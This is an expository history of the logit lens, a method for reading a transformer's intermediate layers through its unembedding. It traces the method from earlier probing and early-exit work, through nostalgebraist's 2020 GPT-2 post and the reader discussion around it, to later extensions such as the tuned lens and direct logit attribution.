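# The logit lens: from a pseudonymous blog post to tuned lenses and laboratory practice

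## How a transformer predicts, and how its middle layers were read before August 2020

The logit lens is a method for reading the intermediate layers of a language model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into word predictions. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, showing which words the model would predict if it stopped there. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described the method in August 2020, using OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Researchers at universities and AI companies have since corrected it, extended it and argued about what it proves.

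### From text to a prediction

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. BERT and GPT-2 are both transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes as the standard design for large language models.

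A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then changes the vector. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024. A token position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer, and "layer 0" means the starting vector, before the first layer.

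What matters most for this subject is how a layer makes its change. It does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes a second vector and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the hidden state after l layers and F_l is the computation of the next layer. In that computation, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. F_l therefore also depends on the hidden states at other positions, which the formula leaves out. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running sum at one position as the residual stream, which every part of the model reads from and adds to. Because each layer adds to this sum, a middle hidden state has as many numbers as the final one. The step that converts the final state into words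 can therefore also be applied to a middle state, whether or not the result makes sense.

The conversion begins with layer normalisation, which brings the hidden state to a standard size by subtracting the average of the numbers in the vector and dividing by their standard deviation. It then multiplies and shifts each number by amounts that the model learned in training. Transformers also normalise inside the stack. Early designs did this after each block of computation, and modern ones do it before. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix written W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. For each token, the model multiplies the hidden state by the token's row, number by number, and adds up the products to get the token's logit, or raw score. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each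 result by the total.

As a small example of the arithmetic, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states of two numbers, and its final hidden state is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.73 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| the | (-1, -1) | -2 - 1 = -3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

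The model predicts "cat", but it also gives "dog" a substantial probability and "the" almost none. The example leaves out normalisation because the vector has only two numbers. Subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation would turn (2, 1), and every other state whose first number is larger, into (1, -1). Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers, so normalisation removes far less of their information.

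Researchers use the KL divergence to compare two such distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all tokens, of p × log(p/q), where p and q are the token's probabilities under P and Q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and large if Q gives very little probability to a token that is likely under P. Swapping P and Q can change the result. For example, if P is the toy prediction and Q gives each token a probability of one third, the divergence of P from Q is about 0.70 bits (using base-2 logarithms), while the divergence of Q from P is about 1.76 bits, because P gives very little probability to "the".

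Perplexity compares a model's predictions with real text instead. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred. If the toy model made the same prediction twice, and the next token was "cat" once and "dog" once, its perplexity would be about 2.27. Lower is better, since a perfect prediction scores 1 and an even guess among three tokens scores 3.

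### What researchers could see of the middle layers by 2020

Anyone with a copy of the model can print the 768 unlabeled numbers in a hidden state, but the model relates hidden states to its vocabulary only at the last step. By mid-2020, researchers had found several ways to interpret hidden states from earlier layers.

Attention was the most obvious place to look, because the attention step produces a weight for every pair of positions, and these weights can be drawn as a map. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that some of BERT's attention heads concentrated on punctuation-like separators or on a fixed offset, such as the neighbouring token. Others linked verbs to their direct objects, or two mentions of the same thing to each other, with high accuracy. Such a map shows where a layer draws information from but not what the information is, and critics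 doubted that it explained the model's output at all. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, cited such doubts as their reason for studying the hidden states instead. They fed small classifiers the hidden states from every layer of BERT models trained to answer questions, and concluded that earlier layers hold general information about language while later ones hold more of what the task needs.

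Small classifiers of this sort are known as probes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had set out the method for networks that recognise images. For each layer k they trained a separate classifier,

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b),

where the matrix W and the offset b belong to the probe and the network itself stays fixed. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. On ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.94 after the first block, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last, with a single rise, of 0.01, on the way.

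Deeper layers improve the form of the information about the picture, but they do not contain more of it. Alain and Bengio pointed out that no layer can add information that was not in its input. They illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

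A probe is itself trained, however, so some of its accuracy can come from what it learns rather than from what the hidden states already encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. Random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was much better at memorising but almost no better at the real task. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's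 real and random scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on the measure used. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when a language model with random weights replaced the trained one. If that accuracy depended on the probe alone, it should not have dropped. This means selectivity does not cleanly isolate the probe's contribution, although memorisation by probes remains a problem. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as the baseline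 for judging probes.

In practice, a probe also needs a new round of training for every layer and a list of labels fixed beforehand, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses*, a chapter of course material. A researcher who probes for parts of speech learns about parts of speech, whether or not the model uses them in its prediction.

Another line of work started from the residual update. If each layer only adds to what is there, perhaps the layers improve a single description rather than building a new one at each step. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed this as an explanation for some odd findings by other groups. Removing any one layer from an older kind of image network had driven its error to around 90%, about what guessing gives on a ten-class task. Removing one from a residual network did little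 damage, and even shuffling some of its layers raised the error only gradually. Greff and colleagues suggested that the first layer of a group roughly estimates each feature and the later ones refine the estimate. If so, the average difference between an early estimate and the final value should be zero. They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network, and it held for three of the network's four groups of layers. The last group underestimated the values.

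Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let L be the loss, the number that training tries to make small. If the additions F_j are small, the loss at the final state h_N is approximately the loss at an earlier state h_i plus a sum of corrections:

L(h_N) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j

The sum runs over the layers in between. Each term compares the direction of a layer's addition with the direction in which the loss rises. To lower the total, training should push the additions to point the opposite way, so that each layer slightly improves the prediction. In their measurements the additions did point that way, most clearly in the higher layers, while the lowest layers often changed the representation more drastically. They also attached a classifier after successive blocks near the end of the network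 and found that accuracy rose very gradually. In one experiment they applied the network's own final classifier to the last five blocks and found that the next block corrected the predictions for many images that had been narrowly misclassified.

Applying an image network's final classifier to an earlier layer is already the same method as the logit lens, though without the name. The test was limited to the final group of layers because these networks change the size of their hidden states between groups. A transformer's hidden states are the same size in every layer, so it doesn't have this limitation.

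Engineers used middle layers to make models faster, which did not require understanding them. If a middle layer already yields the model's final answer, running the remaining layers wastes time. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, added a classifier, which they called an off-ramp, after each layer of BERT. They first trained the model on a task, then froze it and trained the off-ramps. In use, the model stops at the first off-ramp whose output has an entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) below a chosen threshold. On a test of whether sentences from film reviews are favourable, the smaller BERT took 40% less time and lost 0.6 points of accuracy, or took 47% less time and lost 2.1 points. On a harder and smaller test of whether one sentence implies another, it took 33% less time and lost 3.2 points. *DE³-BERT* (2024) counts DeeBERT among the pioneers of this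 approach, called early exit, for BERT-style models.

With the off-ramps, researchers could plot the quality of the answer at each layer. In BERT, it improved fairly steadily. In RoBERTa, a closely related model, it stayed flat or got worse for a few layers, then improved quickly and levelled off before the top. So the middle layers often contained enough information to produce the answer. But an off-ramp outputs "favourable" or "unfavourable", not tokens, and like a probe it has to be trained to read its layer.

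### BERT's own output layer as the reader

In January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues at National Taiwan University read BERT's hidden layers without any further training. BERT already has a component that turns hidden states into tokens, and in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* they gave it hidden states from layers before the last.

That component came from BERT's training. Unlike GPT-2, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token, BERT sees the text on both sides of a position and fills in blanks. As Devlin and colleagues describe it, the training procedure picks 15% of the positions in a text at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at each picked position. The output layer that makes these predictions has one hidden layer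 in addition to the unembedding. During this training, it receives hidden states only from the model's top layer.

Kao and colleagues ran ordinary sentences through BERT with no blanks, since that is how people use the model on real tasks. They passed the hidden state at every position and layer through the output layer, then counted how often the resulting token matched the input token at the same position. They tested BERT and several sizes of ALBERT, a variant in which all layers share one set of weights, on film-review sentences and two other collections of text.

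In the intermediate layers of most models, the output layer recovered more than 80% of the input tokens. There were two exceptions. Layer 0, the starting vectors, decoded less well, and so did the larger BERT, especially in its earlier layers. Extra training on a particular task changed the scores of only the last few layers. Kao and colleagues printed the decoded versions of one sentence, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", for all layers from 0 to 12. Five of them give the pattern. Nearly all the errors fall in the opening words, which the table shows without the hash signs that mark word fragments:

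| Layer | Decoded in place of "it's a bittersweet" | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ningtonme s a bittersweet | word fragments in place of "and" and "of" |
| 4 | it was s aconsweet | correct |
| 8 | it's a bittersweet | correct |
| 10 | it's a bitter souleet | correct |
| 12 | .'s a sadseet | correct |

The nonsense words appear because BERT splits "bittersweet" into more than one token, and the output layer can get one piece wrong and the next one right. At layer 0 it already gets "bittersweet" and "lyrical" but misses the "and" between them. At layers 8 and 9 it gets every token right. Oddly, it does worse at the top layer, the only one it was trained on, than at the middle layers. BERT's training may be part of the reason. By the percentages above, only 1.5% of positions train the model to output a token that is visible in its input, so it gets little training in copying.

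Kao and colleagues wrote that the reason this works was still under investigation. One possible explanation is that the additive update carries the input token up the stack, while normalisation keeps the states at a similar size. They objected that both versions of BERT have these features yet decode very differently. The architecture alone therefore does not guarantee the result, although it may still be necessary. The results at layer 0 also count against the simplest version of this explanation, because an output layer that only picked up an untouched copy of the input should do best there, where nothing has yet been added.

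They also reasoned that if one output layer can decode nearly all the hidden states, each layer must change them rather little, so repeating a layer should do no harm. For instance, they extended the 12-layer BERT to 15 layers by inserting a copy of each of the first three layers after the original. Most of the enlarged models still decoded to their input, though the largest ALBERT did not. ALBERT-large still reached about 80% when extended to 50 layers. Further training on a task allowed the copies to diverge from the originals, and some of the enlarged BERT-type models then did slightly better than the standard ones. They gained about 1 point of F1 (a score out of 100 for the overlap between the given and the correct answer) on the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0, and 0.6% in accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. There was hardly any gain on film reviews.

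These gains are small. When Kao and colleagues pooled the outputs of several models on SQuAD 2.0, duplication raised the F1 of the smaller BERT from 77.01 to 77.86, but two of the four sizes of ALBERT lost a few hundredths of a point. The comparison favoured duplication in one respect, because the enlarged models in the pool were the best of those tried, while the standard ones differed only in their random starting point. It favoured the standard models in another, because the training settings had been tuned only for them. The safer conclusion is that a pretrained BERT still works with extra copies of its layers.

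The decoded sentences are not necessarily BERT's successive guesses. BERT is trained to fill in blanks, so its target at position i is token i, which is also the input at that position unless it has been blanked out. A hidden state that decodes to the input token may therefore show a prediction in progress or only what is left of the starting vector, and the accuracy scores can't be used to tell which.

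At position i, a next-token model's target is token i+1. Suppose the toy model has just read "the" and reaches the final state (2, 1). It gives "cat" a probability of 0.73 and "the" a probability of 0.005. A blank-filling model at the same position would have to rank "the" first. Somewhere between its bottom and top layers, a next-token model must switch from representing the token it read to predicting the next one.

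In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured how information about the current token gives way to information about the token to be predicted. They trained six-layer transformers of the same design on the same text and changed only the objective. At each layer, they grouped millions of hidden states into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much the cluster revealed about each of the two tokens. In the next-token model, information about the current token shrank from layer to layer while information about the next one grew. In the blank-filling model, information about the current token also shrank at first, as the hidden state took in more of the surrounding text, but it increased again in the top two layers. This is consistent with the 80% that Kao and colleagues found in BERT's middle layers if those layers lose only some of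 the information about the original token, so that it still has the highest score. The models and measures differ too much for a closer comparison.

Voita and colleagues measured how much information each layer held but did not translate the hidden states into tokens. Kao and colleagues did, but only for BERT and ALBERT. For a next-token model, it was harder to foresee what the output layer would produce when applied to the middle layers. It might produce the current token, an early guess at the next one, or words unrelated to either.

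## The 2020 blog post and its 2021 notebook

Applying GPT-2's output layer to its middle layers mostly produced early guesses at the next token. In *interpreting GPT*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and AI, nostalgebraist (2020) reported noticing this while working with the model. The post named the method the logit lens and linked to a notebook, a web document with runnable code, where readers could try it on their own text.

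### One matrix for both ends

The post mainly used the version of GPT-2 with 1,558 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This model has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has a row in a matrix, which the model uses both as the token's starting vector when it appears in the text and, at the end, to compute the token's logit. Researchers call this weight tying. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text, which the post leaves aside.) One reader objected that the GPT-2 code from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, has a separate matrix at the end. nostalgebraist replied that OpenAI's code and the paper on the original GPT both use the same matrix twice.

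nostalgebraist treated this matrix as a dictionary between vectors and tokens. At layer 0 it translates a vector back into the input token, and after the last layer it gives the prediction. The logit lens uses it on everything in between:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U · LayerNorm[h_l]

Softmax follows as usual, and nothing in the formula needs training.

Compare this with what the model itself computes from the same hidden state. If F_L is the last layer's computation, the model's real output is

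final logits = W_U · LayerNorm[h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_L(h_L)]

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) wrote the method out this way in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and pointed out that the logit lens sets all the remaining additions to zero. A lens reading therefore does not forecast what the model will output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the lens for this reason, as a measure of how close a state already is to one from which the answer can be read.

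The post took its vectors from partway through layer normalisation, before the learned scaling and shifting. But later work usually applies the model's complete final normalisation, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) does. The learned scale and shift vary across the vector's components, so omitting them can change how the tokens rank.

### Three ways to plot a guess

The post displayed the lens readings in three ways. To illustrate them, suppose the toy model with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "the" has two layers and a tied matrix, and the current input token is "the". The starting vector is the row for "the", (-1, -1). The first layer adds (1.5, 2) and the second adds (1.5, 0), which gives the final state (2, 1). As before, the example skips normalisation.

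| Point in the model | State | Top guess | Rank of "cat", the final answer | KL divergence of the final prediction from this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (-1, -1) | the (0.91) | 2, tied with "dog" | 3.56 bits |
| After layer 1 | (0.5, 1) | dog (0.59) | 2 | 0.42 bits |
| After layer 2 | (2, 1) | cat (0.73) | 1 | 0 |

To make the plots, nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Two grids each covered a stretch of ten tokens, with a column for each token and a row for every second layer. Each cell showed the layer's top guess, coloured by its logit and outlined if it matched the model's final answer.

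The early guesses were usually wrong, but many were sensible. After "We train GPT-3", an early guess was "000", as if the text were about to give a large number. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the model passed through "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor") before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it guessed "million" and ended on a comma, although the real text continues with "billion". This last example shows that the layers converge on the model's own answer even when it is wrong.

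In general, some of the earliest layers produced nonsense, later layers produced words of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and layers after that produced better guesses. Some positions skipped one of these phases.

A grid of top guesses doesn't show whether the model's final answer ranks second or fifty-thousandth at a given layer, so the second display showed that answer's rank at each layer. By the middle of the network, the final answer usually ranked near the top, even where another token was still ahead of it. The third display used the KL divergence to compare the whole distribution at each layer with the final one. The divergence fell fairly smoothly after the first layer.

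Two other examples fit the pattern less well. In one, the text explained that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, then began a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word ranked low until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist because "when people say" also appears in the first sentence, so simply continuing the repetition would have given the answer early. The other example was a text that repeated itself over and over. Even after several repetitions, the correct continuation appeared only in the upper half of the network.

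The lower layers may register the repetition even though the lens doesn't show it. The lens reveals only information that already lies in the directions W_U uses for tokens, and a layer could record "this text is repeating" in some other direction. Something of this kind must happen in the plasma example, because the model had to carry the word, or the means to find it again, through dozens of layers in which the lens gave it a low rank.

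### Why one dictionary might fit every layer

The method could easily have failed. nostalgebraist noted that a network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes even if each layer first rotated the vector it received. The rotation would lose no information, but applying W_U to the rotated vectors would produce gibberish. The post gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not rotate its vectors this way.

The first is the additive update. A layer that adds nothing leaves the state unchanged, so the coordinate system stays the same by default, and changing it can take a large update. In the toy model, turning (2, 1) by a right angle gives (-1, 2), so a layer would have to add (-3, 1), a vector longer than the state itself. This also answers a reader's question about why the 12th number in a hidden state should have the same association with "dog" in layer 4 as in layer 2. If the layers changed the order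 of the numbers, their additions would no longer line up with what was already there.

The second reason is weight decay, which penalises the squares of the model's weights during training. Suppose a job needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if one layer supplies all of it, but only 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48 if 48 layers share it equally. Training should therefore favour many small changes in the same direction over one large change.

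The first argument is the stronger of the two, but it shows only that shared coordinates are easy to learn. Additive updates do not guarantee readable layers, as results with the larger BERT had already shown. GPT-Neo, which nostalgebraist tried the following year, also uses additive updates, and the lens fails on it.

The argument from weight decay is harder to judge because nobody in the discussion trained the same model with and without the penalty. The arithmetic also assumes that any layer could do any part of the computation, but a layer that uses an earlier layer's result must come after it. Both arguments also imply gradual change from the start of the network, where GPT-2's readings changed most abruptly.

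### The input that seemed to vanish

nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to decode to the input token and the late layers to the output, with a gradual changeover in the middle. Each position has 48 layers in which to turn the token it read into a prediction of the next one, and there seemed to be no reason to hurry. The toy model does it in a hurry anyway, as "the" drops from a probability of 0.91 to 0.05 in one layer. GPT-2 turned out to behave in much the same way. After a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, and the early layers almost never gave back the input token. BERT's middle layers, by contrast, had mostly given it back.

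In the post, nostalgebraist considered but doubted one way the input might survive unseen, in which the model stores "plasma" as "the kind of word that comes after plasma" and later layers work backwards from that. GPT-2's layers do not share weights, so each would have to learn the translation separately. If the model worked this way, the earliest layers should also decode to simple guesses that ignore the context. Often they did, but just as often they gave oddities such as "Garland".

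A reader named Gurkenglas gave part of the answer in the comments, pointing out that the KL divergence is not a distance, so the plots could not support the picture of a state that jumps away from the input and then travels smoothly to the output. The divergence is not symmetric, and the sum of the divergences through an intermediate distribution can be smaller than the direct divergence. For example, suppose P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, R gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and Q gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence of P from Q is 2.33 bits, but the divergence of P from R plus that of R from Q is only 0.95 bits. A layer could therefore be close to both the input and the output even if the input and the output are far apart.

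The choice of measure also exaggerated the jump. With a tied matrix, the starting vector decodes to a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token. This leaves almost none for the tokens the model will eventually predict, which makes the KL divergence of the final prediction from this distribution very large. Even an uninformative distribution would almost always have a lower divergence if it were spread out.

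Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead, and nostalgebraist added plots of this to the post. If the input distribution gives its one token a probability of 1, its divergence from a layer's distribution is log(1/q), where q is the probability the layer gives that token. The new plots therefore show how much probability each layer still gives the input token, and a companion plot shows the token's rank.

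There was still a quick change after the first layer, but a much smaller one. The divergence at the input never reached 30 in the new plots, whereas in the original plots it had gone far above 30, where the colour scale stopped. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a list of about 50,000. Its rank varied a lot between positions, and even three commas in the same passage had ranks that changed very differently across the layers. The first "plasma" in the plasma text kept a strikingly high rank.

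nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. The post itself supplied a counterexample. The two tokens "G" and "PT" were not well preserved in the GPT-3 abstract, although "GPT" was appearing there for the first time. A note at the top of the post says that the new plots arguably resolve some of the confusion. The original summary, which says that the model does not keep its inputs around, stayed as it was, so a reader who stops there gets the stronger claim.

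The softer version agrees better with the gradual loss of information about the current token that Voita and colleagues had measured, since that information could fade gradually even if the top guess flips at once. Another reader proposed a direct test: train a linear model to recover the input token from each layer. If it succeeded by using directions that hardly affect the output scores, that would explain why the lens misses the input. nostalgebraist liked the idea but doubted that such directions exist, because GPT-2 has to represent 50,000 tokens with 1,600 numbers, which leaves little spare room. Nobody reported a result in the discussion.

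Other readers tried to explain the jump. One suggested that the starting vector is a prediction from a single word and the first layer adds hundreds of words of context, so the prediction should improve greatly. This explains the improvement but not why the starting vector decodes to the input token, which is a poor prediction of the next token even without context.

Weight tying may account for that. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model. One version uses the same matrix for input and output, and the other uses separate matrices. The researchers fitted the best linear map between the tied matrix and each separate one, then measured how well the tokens' vectors lined up, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The tied matrix scored 0.719 against the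 output matrix and 0.525 against the input matrix. Early in training, the tied matrix receives much stronger corrections from the output end than from the input end, so it mainly learns to predict tokens. Scaling up the corrections from the input end reduced the bias toward the output matrix.

This puts the early layers at a disadvantage. Lopardo and colleagues measured the effect with the tuned lens, a later version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. The tied model's starting vectors were about 9.2 bits away from the final prediction, against 7.0 bits in the untied model. A tied model starts each position with a vector suited to predicting the token it has just read, which is seldom the next token. Its first layers would have to undo this before anything else, and that would look much like the jump described in the post. This connection to the post is an inference,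 since Lopardo and colleagues did not study GPT-2, and their two versions of OLMo differed in training data as well as in tying.

Their figures also suggest that the puzzle depends on the type of model. In the untied OLMo, the input and output matrices hardly line up without a fitted map, scoring 0.012. There is therefore little reason to expect the lens to return the input token even at layer 0, and so no disappearance after the first layer to explain.

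### What the post could and could not support

nostalgebraist was open about the method's limits. The post chose the word "lens" because it is one way of getting information out of the hidden states, and it warned that they probably contain other information that token scores cannot reveal. It marked as speculation its broader idea that GPT-2 "thinks in predictive space", turning inputs into predictions at once and then refining those predictions in light of each other.

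That idea led nostalgebraist to worry about cases where the model gives a very low probability to the word that actually comes next. The late layers at that position then hold a bad guess, so later positions might not have clear access to the real word. To fix this, nostalgebraist suggested mixing the real word's vector into the late layers, which might produce better text, but backed away from the proposal after working through the problem in the comments. GPT-2 evidently handles such cases, as it did with "plasma", so it was premature to assume that it needed this change.

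The post based its statements about "most cases" on plots for a handful of passages and did not average over a body of text. Later papers by Belrose and colleagues and by Lopardo and colleagues state the result more firmly, crediting the post with finding that GPT-2's predictions converge "roughly monotonically", meaning that they generally get closer to the final answer with each layer. The plots are consistent with this, but they don't measure how often a layer moves the prediction further away.

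The post also includes no causal tests. A token's high score at layer 20 shows that the state points in that token's direction, but the later layers might not use this and might produce the same answer in another way. *Beyond the Training Horizon* draws this distinction explicitly and pairs its lens readings with experiments that alter the hidden states and measure the effect on the output. Without such experiments, the claim that later layers refine the earlier guesses is only a plausible reading of the plots.

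The post did not survey earlier research either. nostalgebraist reported not having seen the observation elsewhere, and compared the post's view of GPT-2 only to Universal Transformers, a related design that treats the layers as repeated improvements to a guess. Kao and colleagues had used essentially the same technique on BERT seven months earlier. A reader who found their paper much later asked in a comment that people cite it alongside the post. The idea that residual networks refine an estimate step by step was older still, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes, citing Greff and Jastrzębski.

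### The May 2021 notebook

On 17 May 2021, nostalgebraist added a link to a new notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The models included CTRL, which also predicts text from left to right, and GPT-Neo, an open-source replication of GPT-3.

The notebook also took separate readings for each layer's attention step and its feed-forward network (multilayer perceptron, or MLP). The original plots showed only their combined effect. Separate readings can help show whether a new guess came from other positions in the text or from further processing at the same position.

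The software package *transformer-utils* offers the same options. An early release, which lists the post as background reading, plots only logits and probabilities. A later release adds the KL divergence and the separate treatment of attention and MLP. The package can load a model with 2.7 billion parameters in the ordinary version of Google Colab, which runs notebooks online with about 12 gigabytes of memory, so repeating the experiments did not require a laboratory's computers.

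The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 at various sizes. It was close to useless on GPT-Neo, according to Aryaman Arora, who described the notebook's results in a later LessWrong comment. In the smaller GPT-Neo models, every layer before the last decoded to extremely unlikely tokens. Some layers in the larger models made partial sense.

nostalgebraist's remedy was to keep the last layer as part of the decoder:

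LogitLens_ext(h_l) = W_U · LayerNorm[h_l + F_L(h_l)]

The ordinary lens drops every addition after layer l. The extended lens keeps the last one, but computes it from the middle state instead of the state the last layer normally receives. If a model keeps its hidden states in an unfamiliar form until the final layer converts them, the extended lens gives that layer a chance to do so.

Extending the lens also changes what the reading means. In the toy model, the ordinary lens gives "dog" after layer 1. The extended lens also runs layer 2, the only layer left, so it gives the model's final prediction, "cat". At earlier layers, the extended lens shows how useful a state is as input to the last layer, so the last layer may have computed some of what the reading appears to reveal about the state. The last layer also includes an attention step, so a reading at one position can draw on information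 from others. *transformer-utils* has an option that avoids this by keeping only the last MLP.

In a note added to the post, nostalgebraist wrote that the new decoder helps dramatically with some models, but Belrose and colleagues called it only partially successful. When they applied the lens to GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) on an example passage, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

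## First uses in universities and laboratories, 2021 to 2022

The 2021 notebook had begun to treat a layer's attention step and its MLP separately. Researchers at universities and AI companies went further, using the unembedding to read the outputs of single components and then the weights that produce those outputs.

### How a logit splits into parts

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the final hidden state is a sum:

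h_final = e + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here e is the starting vector, and a_l and m_l are the vectors that the attention step and the MLP of layer l add. Each a_l is itself the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own weights over the positions in the text. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so apart from some constant offsets, its final state is the sum of 157 vectors: the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

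A token's logit is the dot product of its row of W_U with the final state. Because the final state is the sum of the components' outputs, each logit can be split into one contribution from each component. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

Suppose the toy model now has separate input and output matrices. Its starting vector is (1, 0), a single attention head adds (1, 0), and an MLP adds (0, 1). The sum is (2, 1), the same final state as before.

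| Component | Vector | Share of "cat" | Share of "dog" | Share of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Attention head | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| MLP | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Final state | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | -3 |

The logit for "cat" gets 1 from the starting vector and 1 from the head. The MLP favours "dog". All three components lower the logit for "the", but only the differences between logits matter, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit changes by the same amount.

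The running totals down the table are logit lens readings. After the head, the lens gives logits of 2 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and -2 for "the". Direct logit attribution gives the change from one reading to the next.

Normalisation complicates this. Subtracting the average and applying the learned scaling work just as well on each part separately, but the division by the standard deviation does not, because the standard deviation depends on the whole sum. The usual solution is to compute it once, from the actual final state, and hold it fixed. If s is that number and γ the learned scaling, a component c contributes

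W_U[t] · (γ ⊙ (c − average of c)) / s

to the logit of token t, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The learned shift adds a constant that belongs to no component. With s fixed, the shares add up exactly to the logit.

They do not predict what would happen if a component were removed. Removing the toy model's head would leave (1, 1), a tie between "cat" and "dog", but only if the MLP still added (0, 1). In a real model, later components take the output of earlier ones as input, so removing one component may change what the later ones add, and it also changes s.

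### What the feed-forward layers add

An MLP's output splits further. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as a sum of thousands of small additions:

MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = f(x · k_i)

For each i, the layer has two learned vectors, a key k_i and a value v_i. It multiplies its input x by the key, and the function f turns negative results into zero. The layer then adds the value in proportion to the result, so it adds more of the value when the input resembles the key.

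To find out what the keys respond to, they drew 10 keys at random from the 4,096 in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that gave the largest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the sentence beginnings often shared their last word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

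Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output matrix, or unembedding, and checked whether its top token was the word that followed the text to which its key responded most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 on, the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times higher than chance but still a small minority of the values. The match was much clearer for some values. One in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts to which its key responded most strongly.

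They knowingly assumed that the layers use the same space as the output matrix, and called this assumption naive. They suggested that the lower layers may not use that space, in which case the method's results for those layers would be wrong.

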